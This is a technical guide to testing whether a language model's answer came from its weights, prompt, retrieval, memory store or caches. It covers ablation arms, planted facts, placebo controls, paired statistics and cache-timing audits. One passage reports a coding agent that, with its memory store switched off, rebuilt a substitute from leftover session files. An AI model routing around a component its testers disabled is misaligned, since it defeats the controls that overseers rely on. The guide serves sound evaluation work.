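# How to Test Whether a Language Model's Answer Came from Its Weights, Its Prompt, Retrieval or Stored Experience

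## The four kinds of memory and what attribution means

Source attribution, for a large language model, is the task of finding out where the information in an answer came from. Assistants built on these models can draw on several stores of information at once. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, the assistant will answer "1889". That date appears in many of the documents the model was trained on. It may also be in a travel guide the user pasted into the conversation, a web page the assistant looked up before replying, or a note the assistant saved last month while helping the same user plan a trip to Paris.

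The reply is "1889" in all four cases, so it does not show which source the model used. A longer reply is little better as evidence, because a model can word a fact from its training as though it were quoting a page, and can link to a page it did not need. The source matters when the fact changes or turns out to be wrong, because correcting the web page does not correct an answer that came from training.

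### Where the information sits

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well, and large models have billions of them. Facts enter the weights as a by-product of training, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the stored knowledge as probability distributions rather than exact records, which helps explain why a model can produce a wrong date as fluently as a right one.

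The prompt is the text the model receives with a request. It contains the user's question and usually a lot of text the user never sees, such as the operator's instructions. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can process at once, including earlier turns of the conversation.

Processing that text creates temporary state. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The KV cache stores these keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

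The cached state of a word can depend on the text before it as well as on the word itself. In the experiments in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a one-sentence document and then a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The document may state that the capital of France is Paris, or that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. The model answers "Paris" either way, but the cached state of the question can differ because the model computed it after different documents.

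In retrieval, a search component finds passages relevant to the question in a document collection, a database or the web, and the system adds the best of them to the prompt before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The model itself keeps nothing between requests. When an assistant seems to recall last month's conversation, the software around the model has saved something in a memory store, a database of items from earlier sessions, and put part of it into a later prompt. Companies use the term "memory" loosely in their products. OpenAI, for example, lists past chats and saved memories as possible sources for ChatGPT's memory feature, but also custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

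A skill is a stored set of instructions for a kind of task. Anthropic's *Skills overview* defines skills as directories of instructions, scripts and resources that its model Claude loads for specific tasks.

### Four types and four descriptors

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a single definition that covers all of this. Memory is a persistent state that is written during training or use of the model, that the system can address later, and that stably influences outputs. Because of the last condition, a search engine or a cache counts as memory only when what it returns enters the generation of an answer and reproducibly affects the result. The output of a tool that the model calls once, within a single turn, does not count unless the system records it and replays it later. The definition is also meant to cover the model's working state during a single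 request, which the paper itself calls transient, so "persistent" is best read as "lasting long enough for a later step to use".

They distinguish parametric memory (in the weights), contextual memory (the text in process and the temporary state computed from it), external memory (documents and databases that the system searches while answering) and procedural memory (records of past events and routines, replayed into later sessions). They describe each by its storage location, its persistence, the path by which information gets in and out, and its controllability. Elsewhere in the paper the list splits the path into writing and access, and controllability drops out. For testing, the version with controllability is the more useful one, since an experimenter needs something to change. Their account of the types, arranged by descriptor, comes to roughly this:

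| Type | Storage location | Persistence | Write and access path | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | The model's weights | Lasts until someone retrains or edits the model | Training writes it; running the model reads it | Low: changes need special editing methods and are hard to revoke |
| Contextual | The current text, activations and KV cache | Transient | Loading the prompt writes it; attention reads it | High over what goes in, less over what the model uses |
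| External | Document collections, databases, the web | Lasts until someone updates the collection | Indexing writes it; search reads it | High: an operator can update, audit and roll back |
| Procedural | Structured records of events, steps and preferences | Lasts across sessions | The system writes it during use and replays it later | Moderate: records can expire or revert to an earlier version, but wrong replays occur |

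Zhang and colleagues add rules for deciding which type of memory a model is using. If the model still answers reliably with retrieval and tools off and no caches from other sessions, the memory is parametric. If it can use the information only while that information is in the current context, the memory is contextual. If the answer depends on what a search returns and the system can cite the passage, that points to external memory. If the model has to replay earlier events to stay consistent, that points to procedural memory.

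These rules classify what a system can do under stated conditions, but they don't establish how it produced a particular answer. For example, a model that answers "1889" when its prompt contains only the question meets the rule for parametric memory, but it may still copy the date from a travel guide when the prompt includes one.

### Storage place and delivery path

The main difficulty with the scheme is that external and procedural memories normally reach the model as text in its prompt, which makes them contextual memory too. Zhang and colleagues call this the "dual identity" problem. They take RAG as the standard case, because the system has to convert retrieved documents to text and add them to the prompt before the model can use them. The same web page can be both external and contextual memory, since "external" describes where it was stored and "contextual" describes how it reached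 the model.

Skills show the same thing on a small scale. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to extract the text of a PDF and summarize it. Claude runs a command that opens SKILL.md, and the instructions in that file enter the context. Claude doesn't open FORMS.md, a companion file on filling in forms, because the task involves no forms. Both files are procedural memory if classified by where they are stored, but only the contents of SKILL.md became contextual, so only they could shape the summary. Anthropic designed skills this way so that an agent doesn't have to read a whole skill for a particular task.

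Some systems use external memory without putting it in the prompt. In kNN-LM, which Zhang and colleagues count as external memory, the system looks up stored examples close to the current text and uses them to correct the model's next-token probabilities. RETRO, another design they discuss, feeds retrieved passages into the model through separate attention layers. Emptying the prompt of such a system would not remove its external source.

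For the ordinary case, where everything arrives as prompt text, Zhang and colleagues propose fixing the source first and then separating the effects. The evaluator first checks whether the search found the right evidence, then whether the answer is faithful to that evidence and cites it correctly. The last step is to measure how well the model uses text in its context, for instance by placing the same passage at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. They recommend this order because a model can't make up for a wrong search result by using the prompt well, and a tester who looked only at the final answer might blame the model for a fault in the index.

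### Other ways of dividing the ground

Other researchers divide memory differently, and the same word can mean different things in different surveys. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory in AI*, recognize only two types, parametric and contextual. They define contextual memory as explicit information outside the weights, including the current dialogue, records of earlier sessions, knowledge graphs and relational tables. Under that definition, saying that an answer came from contextual memory means little more than that it did not come from the weights. Liang and colleagues use three types for language models: parametric memory, working memory (the context window and its KV cache) and explicit external memory.

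Research on agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, tends to divide what Zhang and colleagues group together as procedural memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) separates episodic traces (what happened, and when) from semantic facts, preferences and procedural skills. These terms predate language models. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished memory for events from memory for facts in 1972, and Soar and ACT-R, two computer architectures for modelling cognition, stored procedures separately. The CoALA framework later applied these categories to language agents.

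The split is reasonable because a recalled fact is evidence the model may weigh, whereas a recalled skill is something the agent may carry out, with consequences outside the conversation. Yet Ding and colleagues also observe that in current agents, skills, facts and event records are often the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag. For attribution, this favours grouping event records and skills together, since they are stored in the same place and reach the model by the same path. They still need different measurements, because a saved event shows up in what the answer states, while a skill shows up mostly in the steps the agent takes.

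### Contributive and corroborative attribution

When someone says an answer "came from" a web page, they may mean that the page supports the answer or that the page caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution, and puts both in one framework. An attribution pairs a piece of the output with a source, and an evaluator scores the pair. The attribution is accepted if the score reaches a chosen cutoff. The two kinds differ mainly in the evaluator they use.

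A corroborative evaluator compares the output with the source. It may check for the same words, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, meaning that the output follows logically from the source. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model. An encyclopedia page that gives 1889 corroborates the Eiffel Tower answer even if the assistant opened the page only after writing its reply.

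A contributive evaluator estimates how the output would have changed without the source. The encyclopedia page contributed if, without it, the assistant would have given another date or none. How large a change counts depends on how the evaluator is defined. Worledge and colleagues take a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers, and imagine retraining it without one document. If the new model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the original claim no longer follows from the new answer. If the new model answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute under this test, because only the wording has changed. An evaluator that instead measures how much the probability of the original output changes could count the document as contributive in both cases.

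Their formal definition of contribution covers only training documents. An appendix extends it to text in the prompt by changing the counterfactual to what the output would have been without the source in the context. Tests on a running assistant rely on this version, and the same counterfactual applies to a search index or a memory store.

The two kinds of attribution can disagree in either direction. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing the influence of training data sometimes flag documents whose content has nothing to do with the output. Some labelling schemes allow the opposite mismatch by design. *CiteEval* (2025) sorts the sentences of an answer by origin, and assigns a sentence to the model's own knowledge only if its content can be neither found in nor reasonably inferred from the question, the retrieved text or the rest of the answer. If the encyclopedia page is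 in the prompt, it therefore labels "1889" as retrieved, even if the model produced it from its weights. This convention is sensible for checking citations, but the label is not evidence of what caused the answer. Passing the citation check in the source-first rule is not evidence of cause either, because a system can pass it while answering from its weights.

### Necessary and sufficient sources

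A causal claim also requires distinguishing necessary sources from sufficient ones. A source is necessary if the model can't give the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can give the answer from that source alone. Suppose a user asks how many years lie between the opening of the Eiffel Tower and her grandmother's birth, and the birth year exists only in a saved note. The note is necessary but not sufficient, because the model also needs the year the tower opened, 1889. For the original question about the tower, a pasted travel guide is sufficient but not necessary if the weights also hold the date.

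Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, turn both ideas into measurements for passages in a prompt. They record how often the model answers correctly with no context, with the full context, with only the highest-scoring passages, and with everything except those passages. Two ratios follow:

- Sufficiency = (accuracy with top passages only − accuracy with no context) ÷ (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)
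- Necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without top passages) ÷ (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context, 80% with the full context, 76% with only the top passages and 70% with everything except those passages. Sufficiency is (76 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.9, and necessity is (80 − 70) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.25. The top passages alone produce 90% of the full context's improvement, but the remaining text alone produces 75% of it, so it can largely replace them.

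Both ratios depend on a gap between accuracy with full context and accuracy with none. If the weights already supply most of the answers, the gap shrinks towards zero and the ratios become unstable or meaningless. Trinh and colleagues compute them on a model that has not trained on the material, so that the scores reflect its reliance on the context. Even then, "sufficient" means sufficient together with the weights, whose influence no change to the prompt can remove.

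Their example of the problem uses pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. A passage in the prompt correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1.x. The passage supports the model's answer, but a method that scores passages by removing them may give it a low score, because the model can produce the same answer from its weights. A low score may therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that its information is already in the model's weights.

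## Designing the comparison: what to switch off and how to count the results

To find out whether a source caused an answer, a tester runs the system without that source and looks for a change. Researchers call this an ablation and each configuration an arm. The tester lists every channel by which information can reach the model, finds the switch for each, checks that the switch works, runs the arms, and compares their answers to the same questions.

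According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a log can record that a document entered the prompt, but finding out whether the answer depended on it requires an ablation or a replay. They treat a model's own citations as the weakest kind of record.

### Listing the channels

Most testers will remember to switch off the search tool and remove the uploaded file. Other channels are easier to miss because the software around the model fills them where the user can't see.

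| Channel | How information reaches the model | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's software puts it before the conversation | Use one minimal version in every arm |
| Conversation | The software resends earlier turns with each request | Start a new conversation for every question |
| User profile | The software inserts saved facts about the user | Use an account with no profile |
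| Files | The user uploads them, or an agent opens them in its working folder | Start from an empty folder |
| Search | The system adds the passages it finds to the prompt | Disable it, or make it return nothing |
| Other tools | Results from databases, code or connected apps enter the prompt | Remove them from the tool list and block the network |
| Memory store | The software inserts saved items, or the model requests them | Connect an empty store and disable saving |
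| Skills | The agent loads instructions from stored files | Uninstall them, including any that came with the software |
| Server-side conversation state | The provider keeps earlier turns, and the request carries only an identifier for them | Send no identifier |
| Caches | The provider or operator reuses earlier computation or a finished answer | Needs tests of its own, described in the next section |

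The same item can arrive by several of these channels. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a software package for controlled experiments on agents. TRACE can deliver a saved memory in the system prompt, in a hidden message before the user's question, through a memory tool, or in a file in the agent's workspace. Turning off one of these routes may leave the others open.

A tester can't switch off the weights, and can isolate them only by turning everything else off and sending the question alone, which researchers call closed-book testing. Every arm must also use the same model, but providers sometimes change the model behind a name. TRACE therefore records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. It can also run the arms in random order so that a change halfway through doesn't affect only one arm.

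### Checking that the switches work

An ablation may remove less than its name implies. A memory ablation in *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed the agent's stored observations from the model's input, but the software that checked the agent's actions still used them. The result therefore measures the effect of taking memory out of the prompt, which may be smaller than the effect of taking it out of the whole system.

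Information can also leak in from the tester's computer. Pi, the agent software underneath TRACE, normally loads any instruction files and skills it finds there. Hagar turned this off, started each run in a new temporary workspace, and logged the complete request sent to the model. That log is the best evidence of whether a switch worked. If the memory store is off and a saved note still appears in the request, the switch failed.

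When a component is switched off, an agent may find another way to get what it provided. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had no memory store and built a substitute from session files the software had left on disk. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends recording, for every task, whether the arm without a component could still reach that component another way.

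The arm without the note needs a new session, because deleting a note mid-session leaves the agent able to act on what it already read. For the same reason, *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) continues to credit a memory entry with an agent's later actions after the entry's text has left the input.

The opposite fault is a source that is on but never used. Jarmak describes a candidate task for a comparison of agents with and without a tool. The agent with the tool worked for 41 turns without calling it, so in effect both arms ran without it. Such tasks don't measure the tool's contribution, and the tester can exclude them from that comparison. The tester has to set the rule for excluding them before anyone sees which arm won, or it becomes a way to improve the result.

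### Planted facts

A planted fact is an invented detail that nobody could guess, placed in exactly one source. Suppose a tester makes up a library called the Orvane Reading Room. The prompt gives its locker code as 7316, and a page in the search index gives a shelf mark of KV-2085. A saved note gives the librarian's name as Tessaly Brandt, and a skill file gives the booking reference format as "ORV" followed by nine digits. The tester then asks for all four details in every arm.

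Each detail should appear when its source is on (the positive control) and disappear when its source is off (the negative control). If the model gives the shelf mark with search off, the information is still reaching it, perhaps through a saved copy or a cached answer. If the model can't give it with search on, the search may have missed the page, the software may have dropped the passage, or the model may have ignored it. Checking whether the passage is in the request log distinguishes the last case from the other two.

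The tester should first ask for the details with everything off, to confirm that the model can't guess them. The tester should also invent new details for each arm. Otherwise, an assistant with memory may save the shelf mark while search is on and repeat it when search is off, making the switch look broken.

*Delivery, Not Storage* used ten planted facts to compare two ways of carrying information through a long coding session. The software regularly replaced the conversation so far with a summary, a step called compaction. The summaries lost all ten facts at the first compaction. A memory store whose contents the software inserted into the prompt delivered all ten through 138 compactions. The last summary contained none of them, so they almost certainly came from the memory store, though the evaluation was small.

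A planted fact shows whether a channel works, but not where the original answer came from. If the model gets the shelf mark through search, the search channel works, but the model may still have taken "1889" from its weights. The method is also hard to apply to the weights, because planting an invented fact there requires training the model on it.

### Choosing the arms

Most of the channels in the table fall into four groups that a tester can switch: text placed directly in the prompt, retrieval and tools, the memory store, and skills. The question itself always stays. Four switches give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, combinations. A smaller design uses ten of them:

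| Arm | Number | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1 | How the system normally performs |
| Everything off | 1 | Whether the weights are sufficient |
| One source removed | 4 | Whether that source is necessary while the other three are present |
| One source alone | 4 | Whether that source is sufficient together with the weights |

The removal arms and the single-source arms can give very different impressions of the same source. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran all eight combinations of three tools on 400 graduate-level theorems. The agent had to translate each theorem from English into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It could have error messages from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up definitions, and a draft from a specialized translation model. With no tools, 19.75%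 of the translations were faithful to the original, and with all three, 60.5% were. In percentage points, their results work out as follows:

| Tool | Change when added to no tools | Change when removed from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | +41.5 | −24.5 |
| Search | +13.25 | −1.75 |
| Draft translation | +4.75 | +1.5 |

A tester who only removed search would conclude that it hardly matters, while one who only tried it alone would find it valuable, and each would be right about the configuration they tested. Search and the compiler draw on the same installed library, so error messages can supply much of what a search would have found. The comparison is flawed because the no-tools arm gave a single reply while the others worked in several steps, so some of the 13.25 points may come from the extra steps. The extra steps can't explain most of the difference, because search still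 adds 11.5 points when both arms have the translator.

Jarmak draws the general rule that an ablation result depends on the configuration in which the component was removed. A finding such as "retrieval contributed 2 points" is therefore incomplete without a list of what else was switched on.

The ten-arm design leaves out the six arms with exactly two sources on. These matter when an answer combines information from two places, such as a pasted document and a saved note. The ten arms will show that both sources are necessary, but only the arm with just those two on can show that they are sufficient. Testing 200 questions five times each takes 10,000 runs with ten arms and 16,000 with all 16, so it is reasonable to start with ten and add pairs where the results suggest they are needed.

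### Side effects of switching a source off

Switching off a search tool removes the search results, but it also shortens the prompt by removing the tool's description, and it may make the model more or less likely to answer. For example, a model instructed to answer only from the documents provided may, with search off, decline a question it could have answered from its weights. The tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers and keep the instructions identical across arms unless they are part of what is being tested.

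One remedy is to keep the tool's name and description but have it return no results. This holds the tool list constant, but an empty result also gives the model information, and it may respond by saying it couldn't find anything. Running this arm once with the empty tool and once without the tool shows whether the difference matters.

Another is a placebo, meaning irrelevant text in the place where the real material would have gone. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, used one to test 31 published skills for web development. They compared an agent with no skill, with a suitable skill, and with an unsuitable skill within 5% of the same length. The total effect then splits into two parts:

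- Effect of length = result with the unsuitable skill − result with no skill
- Effect of content = result with the suitable skill − result with the unsuitable skill

For Claude Sonnet 4, adding a suitable skill lowered the success rate by 4.2 points, of which 3.3 came from length and 0.9 from content. For GPT-5.1, the loss was 1.3 points, of which 0.2 came from length and 1.1 from content. Without the placebo, the comparison would have shown that both models did worse with skills, but not how much of the loss came from length. The figures are less reliable than the method, because Sonnet's overall score varied by about 4 points between repeats of the same arm.

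As a placebo, *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a few sentences about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat in place of useful experience. Success fell by between 0.7 and 3.4 points across three models, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The passage was not matched to the real records in length, so it controls for the presence of extra text but not for the amount.

Other irrelevant text has hurt performance. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem from scratch, and 104 of the 192 wrong outputs matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), irrelevant stored notes made an agent look things up 18% more often than with no notes. A good placebo therefore contains nothing the model could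 mistake for an answer or a fact it ought to check.

For a memory store, the tester can shuffle the entries so that each question comes with notes from another user or task. This keeps the store's size and format but makes its content wrong. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to the files an agent had saved before its conversation history was cleared. Blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 points, and files with content from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Since files with the wrong content did almost as much harm as blank ones, most of the loss must come from missing the right content.

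A narrower removal can serve as its own control. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers erased every mention of breaking a rock by throwing it hard, a technique that produced extra building blocks, from an agent's memory files. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. If the drop had come from general damage to the files, the other scores should have fallen too.

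The tester also has to decide in advance which arm is the baseline, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick which result to report. Hagar tested whether a saved note about a user's politics changed the news sources that six models cited. A note identifying the user as a Democrat had no clear effect compared with no note, but it produced a small but statistically detectable shift to the left compared with a placebo note about a houseplant.

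### Comparing the same questions

Suppose a tester asks a system 200 questions, once with retrieval and once without, and everything else stays on. The results are:

| | Right without retrieval | Wrong without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with retrieval** | 96 | 58 |
| **Wrong with retrieval** | 10 | 36 |

Accuracy is 154 out of 200, or 77%, with retrieval and 106 out of 200, or 53%, without it. The standard test for paired results of this kind is McNemar's test, which looks only at the 68 questions where the outcome changed. If retrieval made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the 68 should split into roughly 34 and 34. They split into 58 and 10. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference divided by the sum:

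(58 − 10)² ÷ (58 + 10) = 2,304 ÷ 68 ≈ 33.9

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If retrieval had no effect, chance would produce a value as large as 33.9 less than once in 100 million such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the 24-point difference runs from about 17 to 31 points.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise, because an easy question is easy in both arms. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a formula treating the two scores as separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. When a result is close, its significance can still depend on which version of the test is used. In one of Kotawala's cases, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions was just significant by the approximate version of McNemar's test (p =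 0.049) but not by the exact version (p = 0.054). The exact version is safer when few questions change outcome between arms.

It also helps to know beforehand how small a difference the test could detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the difference that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of questions that change ÷ number of questions)

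In that paper's example, 35 of 200 questions changed, which gives 8.3 points. In the retrieval example, 68 changed, which gives about 11.6 points, well below the 24 observed. A ten-arm design allows many such comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Hagar made seven main comparisons and used Holm's correction to raise the standard of evidence accordingly.

Some questions change outcome by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that the model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under identical conditions. Its verdict changed on 7 of them, even though the totals were similar, with 9 rejected the first time and 8 the second. The tester in the retrieval example should therefore run one arm twice. If about ten questions flip in each direction with nothing changed, chance is enough to explain the ten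 that retrieval seemed to spoil, and perhaps ten of the 58 it seemed to rescue. The net gain of 48 questions is a better estimate of the effect than 58.

The 96 questions that the system answered correctly in both arms remain unattributed. They make up 62% of the correct answers in the retrieval arm, so we can't tell from the comparison where most of those answers came from. With retrieval off, the system drew on the weights, the prompt, the memory store or a skill, but with retrieval on, it may have used the retrieved page instead. If the model gets 70 of the 96 right in the everything-off arm, where it has only the question, its weights are sufficient for those 70, though it may still have used the page when it had one. Dividing the credit in such cases requires other methods, which a later section covers.

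### Attributing a single answer

A test on 200 questions measures how the system tends to behave. Finding out where one particular answer came from requires asking that question many times in each arm, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero does not fully remove this variation. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 runs on software tasks in which scores still varied at that setting.

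One run with a saved note and one without it are weak evidence of whether the note affects the answer. If a model gives the right date half the time either way, it will be right with the note and wrong without it in a quarter of such pairs. Twenty runs in each arm are far more informative. If the model is right 18 times with the note and once without it, the note clearly raises the chance of that answer. If it is right 20 times in both arms, it doesn't need the note, and more repeats won't show whether it used the note when it had it.

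The comparison should use the rate of correct answers, not whether the model ever succeeds. Researchers often report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. A high pass@k in a closed-book test is good evidence that the weights hold the information, but it doesn't mean they would normally have supplied it.

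To test an answer the system has already given, the tester can delete one passage from the logged request and sample repeatedly from both the original and the edited version. This tests only the passage's effect on the final step. An agent that had never seen the passage might have searched for something else and taken different steps, and testing for that requires rerunning the whole task without the passage.

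### From results to conclusions

The table below covers one source at a time. "Right" means the system answers correctly at a clearly higher rate than in the arms marked "wrong", over enough repeats to rule out chance.

| Everything on | Source removed | Source alone | Everything off | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The source is necessary in this configuration, and sufficient together with the weights |
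| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The source is necessary but needs something from another source |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | The source is sufficient, but the others can replace it; which one the model used is unknown |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The others are sufficient without it; there is no evidence that this source contributed |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The weights are sufficient; the model may still have used the source when it was on |
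| Right | Wrong | Either | Right | The weights are sufficient alone, but the other sources or a side effect of the removal lead the model astray |
| Wrong | Right | Either | Either | The source, or a side effect of having it on, prevents a correct answer |

The controls take priority over every row. If a planted fact appears in an arm where its source is switched off, the tester can't draw any conclusion from that arm until they have found the leak. If a placebo of equal length changes the answers as much as the real material does, the experiment has shown an effect of extra text, not of the source's content.

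## Ruling out cached answers

An ablation works only if the model produces a new answer in every arm. Suppose a tester asks when the Eiffel Tower opened with search on, gets "1889", then switches search off and asks again. If the application stores old answers and looks them up by the user's question, it may return the stored "1889" without running the model. The tester would then record a correct answer in both arms and conclude that the assistant doesn't need search. Repeating the question would only return the same stored answer. The tester should therefore check for caching before testing any source.

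Three mechanisms can carry something over from an earlier request. Prefix caches keep computation, response caches keep finished answers, and server-side conversation state keeps earlier text.

### Prefix caches

Suppose two requests begin with the same 3,000-token manual and end with different questions. While processing the first request, the provider stores the keys and values the model computed for the manual. When the second request arrives, the provider's software finds that its opening tokens match those of the first, loads the stored keys and values, and runs the model only on the new question to generate a new answer.

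*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains why reusing a manual's cached keys and values should not change the answer. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the manual's keys and values are the same whatever question follows. If the arithmetic is deterministic and the model always picks the most probable token, it will write the same text with or without the cache.

The argument holds only for an exact prefix. Some systems reuse cached passages even when the text before them has changed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that this does not preserve the model's exact behaviour. This reuse is a more serious problem for attribution, because a passage's cached state can depend on the text that preceded it in the earlier request.

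Reusing a cached prefix can change the output even when the prefix matches exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total, and a cached run may use a different order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, sending one request at a time and always choosing the most probable token. Repeat runs matched exactly in all ten configurations with prefix reuse off, but turning it on made 36% to 91% of the tasks depart from the uncached run, depending on the configuration. On single mathematics problems, some answers became wrong and others became right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning on prefix caching changed the text on 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families.

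Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that a response generated with caching is identical to the one the user would get without it. The two studies don't directly contradict this because they measured open-source serving software, but a tester shouldn't rely on the claim when comparing answers word for word.

A prefix cache hit requires the matching text to be in the current request, so it can't supply facts the prompt lacks, and it isn't evidence that the model recalled anything. It can still change the output, which confounds a comparison if one arm hits the cache and another misses. This may happen when web search is switched on or off in Anthropic's API, because that changes the system prompt. Repeating one arm may not reveal the problem. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that the cached and uncached paths each gave identical output on every repeat when the cache started in the same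 state, but that their outputs differed from each other. It is safer to turn prefix caching off in every arm.

### Response caches

A response cache returns a stored answer without running the model. The simplest kind does this only when a request is identical to an earlier one. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, offers a cache that compares the API key, model, endpoint type, streaming mode and full request body. An operator can turn it on in a saved preset, so a tester may be using it without asking for it.

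A semantic cache matches questions by meaning. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. When a new question arrives, the cache finds the stored question with the most similar embedding. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it sends the new question to the model.

Similar questions can need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer asking how to pause a subscription and another asking how to cancel one. On the paper's benchmarks, a loose similarity threshold returned a wrong answer on 11 to 34% of requests, although a human check found labeling errors that make these rates too high. *TweakLLM* (2025) found that at a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of cache hits failed to answer the question.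 With a different matching model and a threshold of 0.97, only 3% failed, but the cache found only about a fifth of the reusable answers.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) attributes wrong matches in semantic caches to the embeddings, which may change little when someone adds a constraint that changes the required answer. Questions in a controlled test often differ by this kind of detail. A semantic cache could return the stored answer about the Orvane Reading Room's shelf mark in response to a question about its locker code, and the tester might blame the model for the error.

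TweakLLM is a cache that uses a small model to rewrite a stored answer for the new question. The wording can therefore be new even though the content comes from an earlier request.

### Conversation state on the server

A request to OpenAI's API can include the ID of a previous response or a stored conversation instead of the earlier turns themselves. The server retrieves those turns and adds them to the prompt before running the model. If one of them contains the date the Eiffel Tower opened, the date is in contextual memory, even though it isn't in the text the tester just sent.

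OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and a developer can prevent this by setting "store" to false. Items in a stored conversation have no 30-day limit. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar default for its Interactions API. A saved OpenAI response doesn't enter later prompts automatically, so leaving out its identifier keeps it out of a test.

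The input token count can reveal unexpected text in the prompt, such as earlier turns, which OpenAI bills as input. If a 20-token question normally comes to 150 input tokens with its instructions and tool descriptions, but comes to 2,400 in one arm of the test, something has added text to the prompt. A memory store can also add text, and a later section covers how to test for one.

### Detecting a cache by timing

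Users can't usually see a provider's cache, but they can look for it by timing replies. A cached prompt needs less processing, so the model can begin its answer sooner. Gu and colleagues used this timing difference to audit 17 providers in September and October 2024. They measured time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the reply, by limiting each reply to one token.

Their prompts were 5,000-token strings of random letters. They sent a new string to produce a miss. To attempt a hit, they sent a string up to 25 times to fill the cache, then sent either the same string or one that shared its first 95%. They collected 250 timings from each procedure, in random order. Sending the two parts of the hit procedure from different accounts also let them test whether users shared a cache.

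They compared the timings with a one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each time, the test subtracts the share of misses finished by then from the share of hit attempts finished by then. The test statistic is the largest such difference. For instance, if 70% of the hit attempts but only 30% of the misses finish within 0.4 seconds, the difference at that point is 40 percentage points. The test is one-sided because only faster hits count as evidence of caching.

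Gu and colleagues set the significance level at 10⁻⁸, so a test on a provider without a cache would give a false positive at most once in 100 million tries. With 250 timings on each side, the difference must be at least about 27 points to reach that level.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at 8 of the 17 providers tested. At 7 of those, all users shared a cache for at least one model. These results describe the providers before the researchers notified them in October 2024. At least five then made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations.

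The audit could miss a cache. It found no significant difference in DeepSeek's timings, even though DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens. Detection also fell to chance as prompts got shorter, so timing is little help in detecting prefix caching on a one-line question.

One of their checks can also tell a prefix cache from a response cache. OpenAI's embedding model responded faster to prompts that began the same way as earlier ones, but its output changed when they changed the ending. So the server was reusing part of the computation, not returning a stored result.

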